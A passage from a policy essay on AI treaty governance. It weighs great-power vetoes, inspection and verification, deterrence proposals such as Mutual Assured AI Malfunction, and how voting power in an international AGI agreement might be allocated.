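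The technical differences matter more for estimates of how much damage a veto would do. Critics of the comparison may be too pessimistic about verification. Baker, as summarised by Hatz, argues that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking past nuclear agreements if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. But this argument applies much more to large training runs than to research.

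### Published arguments about great-power vetoes

Scher and colleagues make the clearest published case for great-power vetoes over AI. They want control of the agreement to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and they expect to add other states with significant power or leverage over AI to the council. Recent American policy supports their view of what is feasible. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a White House official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A government with that position is unlikely to accept binding decisions by a majority of other states.

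Another argument for formal vetoes is that some states could stop a project anyway. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the data centres involved. Each rival would in effect have a veto that no treaty had granted. One inference from this proposal is that a formal veto might persuade such states to object at a meeting instead of attacking. This argument resembles the original case for the UN veto and has the same weakness, because states with a formal veto could still attack.

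Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it governs the world. It warns that excluded countries might try to prevent this by stealing models, taking shortcuts on safety or bombing data centres. Forethought would offer these countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but would give authoritarian states little formal power. It argues that several democracies would check one another if one became more authoritarian. These views are tentative and limited to this scenario.

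Any such assurance would be hard to make "credible", because if the project became as powerful as Forethought fears, nobody outside it could make it keep a promise. An off switch in Beijing would protect China better than any assurance, but it would also let an authoritarian government shut down the project. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. CSIS reports that China has already warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

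Forethought also wants each country's voting share to be fixed in advance. If votes depended on population, as they partly do in the EU, a government with AGI might gain control by creating large numbers of digital citizens. The risk is speculative, but a fixed share avoids it with little downside.

The superintelligence treaty is the clearest alternative to great-power vetoes. Chatham House, a British policy institute, gives a more general reason not to let everyone block decisions. It warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus could reduce an AI agreement to the weakest terms that all members would accept, and that the UN lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up. The historical cases support the first warning. Sponsors removed sanctions from the first Syria draft and the authorisation of force from the Hormuz draft, but permanent members still vetoed both.

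The two sides disagree less than their voting rules suggest, because a veto does not have to cover every decision. The US-China agreement could keep its strongest protection, the rule that large training runs need both governments' approval, and give up the veto over inspections. China, Russia and the United States accepted something similar in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows challenge inspections that no single state can veto. Their acceptance is encouraging, but governments have been afraid to request these inspections. An AI agreement would need routine inspections, so that asking for one did not amount to accusing a great power of cheating.
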